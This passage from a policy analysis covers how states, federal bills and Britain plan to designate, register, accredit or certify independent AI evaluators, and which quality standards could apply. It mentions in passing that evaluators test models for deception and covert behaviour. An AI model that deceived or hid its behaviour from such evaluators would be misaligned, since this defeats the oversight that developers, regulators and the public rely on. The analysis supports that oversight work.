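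Two IVOs could work towards the same outcome but tolerate very different numbers of leaks, which would invite the race to the bottom that Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared. Interviews in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* suggest this worry is realistic. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said that no hard standards define sufficient testing, and that numbers are hard to compare across firms if each invents its own method. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that in every engagement she works out with the client what a good result would be.

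Fathom proposes baseline criteria that every evaluation must address, while allowing additional ones. That would help, but if the state wrote the baseline, it would be doing some of the work that the IVO model leaves to private experts, and letting the IVOs write it would mean they set their own minimum standard.

### Designation in California

California's governor signed SB 813, the state's IVO law, on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the Government Operations Agency in charge, an administrative agency that includes the state's technology department. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish application requirements and designation criteria, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

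An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the criteria, and any documents the agency needs to check its claims. It must also set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. This could be the most useful requirement, because a designated IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its application, so the agency can compare the IVO's current practice with what it proposed.

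The agency has yet to write the criteria, but the law requires it to consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics behind that assessment, whether it has enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. A company that dislikes its result can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year, and a common complaint about credit-rating agencies is that their clients can do the same.

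The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

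The list is broad, and the last item makes sense for organisations that may hold confidential details of unreleased models. But the law only requires the agency to consider these failings and sets no fixed penalty for any of them, so the agency could respond to most cases with a warning.

The statute's 2028 deadline applies only to the agency, although *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the date by which would-be IVOs must obtain designation. No evaluator has to become an IVO, and the agency has no date by which it must designate the first one, so California may have no IVOs until well into 2028 or later.

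The law also does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability.

The first drafts gave AI companies much more legal protection than the final law does. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. If a system certified by one of these bodies later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption. Under the final law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the act is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. As worded, the clause depends on the standard and not on who carried out the audit, so an undesignated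 auditor who followed the same standard would apparently help its client just as much.

The law also leaves unclear which evaluators can apply. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. On a narrow reading, SecureBio could not qualify, because testing a model on biology is not an audit of a company's controls. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register with the agency. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analyzes, also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which would have suited specialists in new models better. The agency will have to settle the question when it writes the criteria.

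### California's compulsory register

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, takes nearly the opposite approach. Under the text given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California law on AI systems without joining the agency's register. The register works like a licence for this kind of audit, though not for other evaluations.

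To register, an auditor only has to submit its name and contact details, the laws under which it conducts audits, any accreditations it holds, a description of at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence before registering it.

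The requirements apply afterwards. An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, and auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. A draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final rule restricts such jobs only during the audit, so an auditor could begin negotiating one as soon as the audit ends.

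A compliance auditor's report must describe material gaps in the evidence, information or access that the auditor had. This duty would be valuable well beyond compliance audits. The law does not impose it on evaluators of new models, so readers still depend on organisations like SecureBio to disclose such gaps voluntarily.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency may remove a violator from the register and refer it to the attorney general, after written notice and a chance to correct the violation or contest the decision. Removal would end a firm's right to sell these audits in California, a much heavier penalty than losing CREST accreditation. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the rules, it instead refers the case to the state's accountancy board, which investigates under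 its own procedures.

The register could be expensive for a small field. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, put the agency's costs at $5 million to $10 million a year. Fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but if 50 auditors (the number is a guess) had to cover that sum, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The state may choose to charge less, but even then a small evaluator might well decide that compliance audits are not worth the fee.

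The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version as premature. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, its witness argued that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would encourage audits of inconsistent quality. Businesses that might face audits have an interest in making this objection, but it is serious, since a weak auditor could register if its paperwork were in order. The agency is expected to have published its IVO criteria a year before the register becomes compulsory, and these may give clients a better guide. The register will also list each auditor's accreditations, which could make private marks more useful.

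### Connecticut's pilot and Ohio's bill

Connecticut has come closest to Fathom's model. In May 2026 its legislature passed HB 5222, which allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against the state's standards on risk and harm. A company whose product passes can use the verification to support its case in private lawsuits. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) official summary of a related bill describes the pilot's purpose as ensuring compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, which is narrower than product safety in general.

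The related bill, SB 5, also became law. According to BABL AI, the bill's pilot starts on 1 July 2027. HB 5222 replaced that pilot with what the Connecticut General Assembly calls "substantially similar provisions". Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires a research institute at the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot by 31 January 2029. The institute will examine how many companies took part, how well the verification standards worked, whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm, and whether the state should keep it. It must also recommend legislation on reciprocity with other states where useful, which could spare evaluators from qualifying separately in each state.

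If the pilot starts in July 2027, the institute will have at most 19 months of experience to judge. That is long enough to count the companies that joined, but probably too short to find out whether verified products cause less harm. Careful companies are also the most likely to volunteer, so a good record among verified products might reflect which companies signed up rather than what the IVOs did.

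Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would have the attorney general grant voluntary licences to IVOs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are rigorous enough for the risks it chooses to assess. The state could revoke the licence if the IVO's independence were compromised or its methods became obsolete. California's list does not mention obsolete methods, although they may be the most common reason good evaluators become bad in such a fast-changing field. The bill had not passed by October 2026. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study of IVOs.

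### Laws that require an audit

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers but names no authority to decide who qualifies. Developers will presumably make that judgment themselves at first, though a regulator or court may later disagree.

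An Illinois developer could hire an IVO designated in California and cite the designation as proof of competence. Illinois would then provide customers for IVOs, which SB 813 does not do. But California's criteria are not due until the start of 2028, so the first Illinois audits may take place before California has any IVOs.

Two federal proposals would require audits and have a public authority license the auditors. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require audits by IVOs twice a year. The main licensing body would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce. The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require very large frontier developers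 to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. By October 2026, Congress had enacted neither.

Kalkar and colleagues object that IVO laws concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risks, and neglect the organisations that use AI every day. Two of them, including Chowdhury, work at Humane Intelligence, which would gain from a wider remit. The criticism fits Illinois and the federal proposals well, because they would do little for a bank worried about its chatbot, but it fits Connecticut poorly, because the pilot there covers AI systems in use and a wider range of harms.

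| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who recognises evaluators | Do evaluators need recognition to do the work? | Must AI companies hire one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Law | Government Operations Agency | No | No |
| **California AB 1405** | Law | The same agency, by registration only | Yes, for audits of compliance with state law, from 2029 | No |
| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Law | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Only for verification under the pilot | No |
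| **Ohio HB 628** | Introduced | Attorney general | No | No |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Law | Nobody | No, but they must be competent and financially independent | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| **Great American AI Act** | Discussion draft | Mainly CAISI | Yes, for the audits it outlines | Audits of frontier models twice a year |
| **FRONTIER AI Act** | Introduced | Department of Commerce | Yes, for the required assessments | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |

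### Whether state designation is still voluntary accreditation

SB 813 effectively creates voluntary accreditation, though not under that name. The agency will examine applicants against published criteria and can withdraw a designation, but evaluators without one can still sell the same evaluations. The main thing missing is a stated scope, because the law does not require the agency to specify which risks or kinds of system a designation covers, though the agency could do so in its criteria.

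The scheme could become less voluntary without any change to the law. If insurers or government buyers began to require designated IVOs, or Illinois regulators treated designation as the normal proof of competence, an evaluator without it would struggle to find work.

The state has a clear advantage over a private accreditor such as CREST because it does not depend on members' subscriptions. SB 813 sets no fee for designation. Officials may still feel pressure to be lenient, since a programme that designated no IVOs would look like a failure. A state can also give verifications weight in court, as Connecticut has done.

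California's agency does not bring much expertise of its own. It must convene working groups to help with the criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but IVOs would assess their employers. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write the rules in its own favour, but does little to counter their shared interest in easy assessments.

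When the state registers or designates evaluators, it lends them its reputation, and clients may read too much into that. Under AB 1405, the register must carry a notice that California does not endorse the auditors on it. SB 813's disclaimer covers only AI systems and models, because the state does vouch for the expertise of the independent verification organizations it designates. From 2029, every advertisement for compliance audits must display a state-issued registration number, which a client could easily mistake for a sign of state designation.

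## What a quality standard for evaluators can require

California's criteria for IVOs, like any private accreditor's standard, will be useful only if a standard can capture what makes an evaluation good, which is the first premise of the case for accreditation. Drafters can write useful clauses about an evaluator's competence, independence, methods and reporting. Methods are the hardest of the four to cover, because a standard can require a firm to justify its test even when nobody knows how to show that the test measures the danger.

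### What laboratories and inspectors already have to show

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that measure lead in drinking water. The standard requires a laboratory to have competent staff, suitable equipment, safeguards for its impartiality, and records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work. Before using a published method, the laboratory has to confirm that it can perform the method properly. If it invents a method, or uses a published one outside its intended range, it has to validate the method by gathering evidence that it suits its intended use. The laboratory also has to estimate how uncertain its measurements are and keep checking its results, for instance by comparing them with those of other laboratories.

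ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, such as firms that examine lifts. Inspectors often use professional judgement where a laboratory would use an instrument, so it matters who pays them and what else they sell. Under the 2012 edition, an inspection body in the most independent category may not design, make, supply, install, own, use or maintain the things it inspects. No inspection body may pay its inspectors in a way that influences their findings.

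An AI evaluator's work can resemble a laboratory test, as when it puts a fixed set of questions to a model, or be closer to an inspection, as when METR staff investigated OpenAI's security incident. A coordinating body could therefore borrow from the standards for both testing laboratories and inspection bodies.

The comparison with laboratories is weakest on reference materials. A water laboratory can buy a sample with a known lead content and check its instruments against it. An evaluator testing for deception has nothing as dependable, because a model that researchers have trained to deceive may not deceive in the way an ordinary model would.

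### Competence

A coordinating body could require a firm to say who designs and runs each type of test, show earlier examples of that work, and bring in specialists where its own staff lack knowledge. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, for now, whoever designates IVOs should check their technical expertise, their knowledge of the field where people will use the system, and their documented quality management. A small consultancy could meet the quality management requirement with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, without hiring a compliance team. Firms that lack a skill could join a consortium if one lead organisation stayed accountable.

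They would also recognise firms only for defined categories of work, so a firm designated to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not use that designation to assess corporate hacking capabilities. California could use the same rule to define the scope of a designation, which SB 813 leaves out.

A standard should probably have a separate clause on capability elicitation, the skill of bringing out a model's best performance, for instance by trying different prompts. The clause could require the firm to record what it tried, what it changed between attempts and how the scores differed. That record would help readers tell whether a reassuring result came from a weak model or from inadequate elicitation.

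### Independence and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Requirements for competence and independence conflict in this field. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, and warn that shared networks and ideas could weaken scrutiny. A strict ban on former employees would exclude some of the people who best understand how the companies work.

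AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the most developed attempt to set conditions for independent evaluations. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it, and the forum published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* calls it a "standard and checklist". Transluce, where Stosz is head of governance, founded and chairs the forum and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. Evaluators therefore wrote a checklist that they would fill in, which is common for a young profession but is a reason to want outside review.

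Its conditions concern access, resources, autonomy and transparency. An evaluator may need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on AEF-1, list access to a system's intermediate states, meaning what happens inside it between the prompt and the answer. Adan and colleagues cite research finding that prompt-and-reply access is insufficient for many rigorous audits.

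AEF-1 also has a recusal rule. Anyone who directly holds shares in the company under evaluation, or has an immediate family member who does, should not take part. This is a good clause because whether someone holds shares is a yes-or-no question that can be checked.

Influence can also come through channels that are harder to check. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by the developer's competitors but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Donors to an evaluator may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. Their father has also been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. The recusal rule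 would cover her shares only if a sister counts as immediate family, and the employment check would miss the offer.

Drafters could close most of these gaps by adding rules on pending job offers, donors' holdings and control by competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum already goes further in one respect in its open letter of September 2026. It wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools might breach the first condition. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, following a 2002 American law that restricts what else financial auditors may sell their clients. That would be costly for consultancies and security firms that sell these services alongside evaluations.

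An evaluator with no shares, job offer or consulting contract may still soften a report because the developer decides who gets access next year, and no clause in a standard for evaluators can remove that incentive. Regular rotation could help, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes it among possible contract terms because it reduces familiarity and the risk of capture. The paper also recommends settling access rights in advance, so that a developer cannot easily restrict access halfway through. But developers have to agree to these terms, and a standard for evaluators does not bind them. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that frontier companies should pay into a common assessment fund, which an accreditor could likewise encourage but not create by itself.

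### Methods

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published testing guidance for third-party evaluators. The network is a group of government institutes, and its members are nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Singapore, and the European Union. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that software grades automatically, often using another language model. The network expects new evaluators to start with these tests.

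The evaluator first writes down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. For a hiring tool, the purpose might be to avoid missing strong candidates or to filter out weak ones, and these call for different measures of success. The network calls what is being measured the measurement construct, for example a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then has to explain why the chosen questions measure that ability and what they leave out.

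When choosing a public benchmark (a ready-made set of test questions), evaluators should inspect individual questions where possible and check several things:

- whether the questions are too easy or too hard to separate one model from another;
- whether there are enough questions, and enough variety, to support a conclusion;
- whether the model may have seen the questions in training, which would inflate its score;
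- whether a human baseline exists, so that a reader can tell if 10 per cent is a good score.

The network advises evaluators who use automatic grading to compare the software's grades with human judgements on a representative sample. This would make an especially good clause because an accreditor could ask to see the comparison without needing to understand the model under test. The network also warns that automation can tempt evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, so they should justify the decision to automate.

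The test procedure should allow fair comparison between models and resemble real use as far as practical. These aims can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt is fair in one sense, but results from a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. If the evaluator revises its procedure during the evaluation, it should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

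The network's advice is more specific than most accreditation criteria, and it complements the Starter Kit that Singapore uses. But it does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, and it excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves the special problems of testing agents to other guides. SecureBio, METR and Apollo Research do much of their most important work in these areas. An accreditor could turn the advice into good clauses for firms that run benchmarks, but the advice would be much less useful for judging a firm that looks for covert behaviour.

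### Honest reporting

Kalkar and colleagues would require an IVO to record its plan before testing begins. The plan would state the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator could change the plan later but would have to document and justify any change, and its report would separate planned tests from later exploration. Without such a plan, an evaluator could run twenty tests and report only one that the system passed. An accreditor can check compliance by comparing the dated plan with the dated report.

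The finding would apply only to what the evaluator examined. The record would list the version, the permitted and excluded uses, the users, the connected tools and anything left out of the review. A new version of the model would need a new review. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, examines whether a result for an older model such as GPT-3.5 is evidence of what AI can do now, and proposes a reporting standard that covers model versions and elicitation methods.

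Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. If an evaluator can publish only a pass or a fail, a developer may gain by withholding a document that would reveal a fault. They cite Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithm and failed to give the state auditor credible, complete and timely data.

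Evaluators could misuse this clause to avoid unwelcome conclusions. An evaluator that wants to keep a client might prefer "insufficient evidence" to "fail". The standard would therefore have to require evaluators to state what they requested, what they received and which conclusion the missing material prevented them from reaching.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, limitations and likely sources of error, but withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. A biology evaluator, for example, should not publish its most dangerous questions, but it could show them to the accreditor in confidence so that someone outside the firm could check that they are sensible.

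### Following every clause with the wrong test

A firm could meet every clause above, with skilled staff, no conflicts of interest, a recorded plan, checked grading and disclosure of every limit it knows about, and still learn little about the risk it is testing for. For example, it might test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by asking 500 multiple-choice questions about biology. A model can know the facts and be useless to a novice in a laboratory, or score modestly and still give dangerously good practical advice.

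The main objection to the first premise is that a standard can require validity, but somebody has to know how to establish it. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate new methods, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that the results of model evaluations hold beyond the test. Kalkar and colleagues point to American nuclear regulators, who compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data, and to drug regulators, who ask for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose. For the worst AI risks, however, there are few real cases to compare a test with.

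Recent evidence suggests that the problem also affects much more ordinary tests. In 2025 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored the abilities they were supposed to measure. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation.

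Official bodies are cautious too. NIST, the American standards institute, has outlined a general standard for testing AI but does not expect to prescribe specific methods, because they are changing quickly. At a discussion of open questions in evaluation reported by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, attendees noted that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not always measure risk.

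A review of published benchmarks provides little direct evidence about the private tests that specialist evaluators build, which may be better. Flawed tests can also be informative. If a model fails an easy test of whether it leaks customers' data, the bank has learned something important, even if passing would have told it very little.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents frontier developers, lists three uses for third-party assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the developer's expertise. An accredited firm that confirms a result by repeating the developer's own test can catch a false report or a careless error, but it will also repeat any flaws in the test. Checking whether the test was a good one takes a different method.

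### Three partial answers

The most direct answer is to accredit firms only on what can be verified now. Kalkar and colleagues would start with expertise and quality management, then require validated methods as these emerge. Meanwhile, a firm would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. This makes the mark less misleading, but much of the objection remains, since a firm could pass at this stage without any evidence that its tests work. The approach helps least with covert behaviour and biological weapons, the risks that most worry many of the people calling for evaluators. Given the same uncertainty, the British government goes further and considers it premature to accredit whole firms.

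Narrow scopes work better where a risk is easy to define. An accreditor can examine the claim "Tests whether English-language chatbots reveal customers' account details" by planting false account details in a trial system and checking whether the firm finds them. It cannot examine "Tests AI safety" in the same way. But dividing a system into narrow scopes can leave gaps between them. Kroll and colleagues (2026), cited by Kalkar and colleagues, argue that safety arises from interactions within a wider system of people and technology, so nobody can infer it from a model's performance alone. Three firms might each test one part of a product correctly and miss a danger that comes from how the parts work together. Narrow scopes also require more applications, which burden small evaluators most.

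Short accreditation periods help keep evaluators' methods current as AI systems change. Fathom points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today, and that evaluators have to repeat tests because the same prompt can produce different answers. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading labs' model releases at about two months. At that rate, the 12-month accreditations in Singapore and at CREST would each span about six releases by a single lab. More frequent renewal would catch obsolete methods, though annual renewal with an extra review after a major change would probably cost less. Neither would improve a test that never measured the risk, since the firm could renew with the same test every time.

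Together these answers make the first premise fairly credible for limited claims about measurable faults in particular systems. When an evaluator assesses the most serious risks of new models, a standard can mainly require it to work carefully and admit what it cannot establish.

### A chatbot that advises patients

Imagine a clinic that wants a chatbot to read patients' descriptions of their symptoms and tell them to stay at home, book an appointment or go to hospital at once. The clinic hires an accredited firm to test it. A reasonable standard could require the firm to:

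- include doctors who regularly make these decisions, and exclude anyone with shares in the chatbot's supplier;
- record before testing which error matters most, probably telling an urgent patient to stay at home;
- use new cases that the model could not have seen in training, and run each one several times;
- have doctors check a sample of any automatic grading;
- name the exact version and list what it did not test, such as children's symptoms or other languages;
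- report "insufficient evidence" if the supplier will not say which model the chatbot uses.

The standard could also require the firm to state its uncertainty in numbers. If the chatbot handles all 300 urgent test cases correctly, the firm can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate for such cases is below 1 per cent. With 30 cases, the limit would be about 10 per cent. In a clinic with 2,000 urgent patients a year, those error rates would affect 20 and 200 people respectively.

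These figures hold only if the test cases reflect how real patients behave. A doctor writing a test case will probably mention the chest pain and the numb arm in the first sentence, but a frightened patient may complain of indigestion and leave out the arm, or read the correct advice and decide to wait until morning. The standard could require the firm to base its cases on real messages, if the clinic has any and can share them lawfully. It could not require proof that the score predicts what patients will do, because test cases alone cannot provide it.

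A study with real patients would come closer to showing whether the chatbot is safe, but it would need the clinic's cooperation, medical supervision and much more time. The supplier might also replace the model before the study ended. If the firm has tested only written cases, the standard can require it to say so prominently in its report and forbid it to call the chatbot safe for patients.

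## Certifying individual evaluators and the courses that train them

Much of an evaluation's quality depends on the skill of the people who do it, such as how well they can bring out a model's abilities. A coordinating body could therefore certify evaluators, or the courses that train them, instead of their employers. Patients rely on this kind of check when they see a doctor, and Britain has chosen it as its first step towards better AI evaluation.

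### The British government's three options

AI assurance is the British term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, and it includes evaluation and auditing. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government estimated that 524 companies sold such services in Britain and that the sector employed about 12,500 people, but it could not say how good the services were. Certificates for AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any. The government considered three remedies.

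Evaluators would earn certification by developing and demonstrating expertise in a subject. For registration, an authority would assess a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard. This would be much harder than joining California's register of auditors. Firms could then show clients that they employed qualified staff, and newcomers would know which courses were worth paying for. But the scheme would need good courses, and someone would have to decide where AI assurance ends and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work begins.

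Under process certification, a firm could obtain a quality mark for a procedure, such as the way it audits systems for bias. Clients would get more consistent services, and international standards would help British firms sell abroad. But certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a cybersecurity scheme, it took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurance firms also combine procedures differently for each client, and certifying a method makes it harder to update. A certificate may also give the false impression that experts agree on a method.

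UKAS could accredit assurance firms directly, which would give them a mark of credibility and easier access to foreign markets. The government thought there were too few standards to support this, and that the services were too varied for one set of requirements. In the near term, it saw more promise in having accredited certifiers check the firms' management systems.

### Why people came first

The government decided that the market was too immature for the other two options to deliver their full benefits. It also did not want an official register of evaluators straight away. It planned to write a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, then work towards a credential, probably starting with AI auditors because auditing is relatively mature. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, whose standard of professional competence helps employers find people with specialist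 skills.

Some of the government's objections to certifying processes apply equally to people. An examination needs correct answers, and a syllabus that teaches one way of testing for deception implies a consensus just as a process certificate would. The best reply is that much of what an evaluator needs to know predates AI. An examiner can already test whether a candidate understands sampling error, keeps proper records and recognises a conflict of interest. This supports certifying evaluators in these basics, but not certifying that they can find the worst dangers in a new model.

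Certifying people would also mean assessing far more candidates, since there are about 24 workers for every firm, judging by the government's figures. But thousands of people can take the same examination, including freelancers who could never afford to be accredited as a firm.

Research for the British government by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. In-house training may work well at a good firm, but recruits at a bad one will learn its bad habits, which a shared syllabus could help prevent.

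### What the consortium has produced

The UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it. According to BCS, the other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The government convened them for an initial year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information evaluators need from their clients.

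BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared, and the government cited that call as evidence of demand. Few organisations know more about professional registration, and BCS's advice may be sound. But as a professional body it could gain from running the register, which is a reason to have people with no stake in the credential review the skills framework.

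The consortium does not appear to have published any of the three documents by early December 2026, about halfway through its year. On 1 December the trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, announced its paper *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. In the announcement, techUK described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" but named no finished output. Nobody can yet earn the proposed credential, and the consortium's current task is only to prepare for it.

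In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had convened the consortium. AI regulation moved to the business department, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The programme still seems to be continuing. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who welcomed the consortium at its launch, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). Burnham also wants international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. However, his plans rely heavily on the AI Security Institute, and his general support for independent checks does not commit him to funding a credential.

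### What practitioners think of certification

Before the roadmap came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology had asked practitioners about such credentials. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on 15 interviews, held from November 2024 to February 2025, with auditors, model evaluators, and people who write standards or run training. Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of certification or accreditation would help.

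They agreed much less about what it should cover. Most named technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management as the core skills, but disagreed about how much of each an evaluator needs and how to apply it. They wanted common standards, but some feared these would reduce the work to ticking boxes. Many thought their own organisation was the best one to do the certifying. Several worked for bodies that already sell training or certificates, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, which train and certify AI auditors.

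Given those interests, the interviewees' doubts are stronger evidence than their support. One who worked in assurance said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to know which are which. Another pointed out that experienced people do not need one more certificate. Groves and colleagues warn that if experienced people don't get certified, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

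Certificates may also become outdated quickly. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so someone who qualified on chatbots might need to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents. A general certificate could also give its holder false confidence in a specialised field. For example, the holder might approve a chatbot that gives financial advice without knowing the rules on selling pensions.

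Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, for instance in technical testing, risk management and law, which people could add to over time. They cite toxicologists, who must recertify every five years. They want curriculum writers to separate the skills every evaluator needs from those specific to a sector, and governments to include AI assurance in national skills programmes. Their interviewees also wanted penalties for malpractice, and two suggested that regulators could impose them.

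Separate tracks seem clearly better than one general certificate, though they would make each examination smaller and more expensive per candidate. We can't tell from the study whether certified people do better evaluations, because it collected opinions, mostly from people who work in the field.

### Who checks the certifiers and the trainers

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. National accreditors such as UKAS assess those bodies against it. A certifier must analyse the job, define the competence it requires, and design examinations that are fair, valid and reliable. It must also have rules for renewing, suspending and withdrawing certificates.

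The standard treats selling both training and certification as a threat to impartiality. Under its 2012 edition, a certifier that does both must manage the conflict and may not suggest that buying its own course makes certification easier. An examiner normally may not assess someone they trained in the previous two years. These rules would matter a lot in AI, where the same organisations often teach the course and award the certificate.

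ISO/IEC 17024 applies to certifiers, not to the schools that prepare candidates. Many owners of professional examinations approve schools as training partners. Typically, a partner pays a fee, teaches from official materials and uses instructors who hold the certificate. The owner still sets the examination, so a poor school cannot simply pass its own students. But the owner earns money from partners and may be slow to drop one that brings in many candidates.

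Wind power has a more thorough voluntary scheme. Turbine manufacturers and wind farm operators run the Global Wind Organisation (GWO), a non-profit that sets training standards for technicians. Its basic safety course covers first aid, manual handling, fire, working at heights and, for offshore workers, survival at sea. GWO-approved certification bodies audit several hundred training providers worldwide. Providers that pass may issue GWO certificates and enter them in a shared database that employers can check. Technicians must refresh their basic safety training every two years.

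| | Certifier of people under ISO/IEC 17024 | Typical approved training partner | GWO training provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks it** | A national accreditor | The owner of the examination | A certification body that GWO has approved |
| **Syllabus** | The certifier defines the competence it will test; candidates may study elsewhere | The owner's official materials | GWO's detailed learning objectives |
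| **Instructors** | Outside the standard, except for conflicts of interest | Usually have to hold the certificate | Have to meet GWO's qualification rules, with limits on class size |
| **Examination** | The certifier's own, which has to be fair, valid and reliable | Set by the owner | The provider's instructors assess their own trainees |

GWO's scheme works partly because the tasks are stable and easy to observe. An instructor can watch a trainee lower a colleague from a turbine, and the correct method will probably be the same next year. The scheme also benefits because the companies that wrote the standard employ the technicians and suffer if one falls. An AI developer, by contrast, may prefer an evaluator who misses things. If the buyers of AI evaluations wrote the syllabus, banks and hospitals would be better authors than the companies that build the models.

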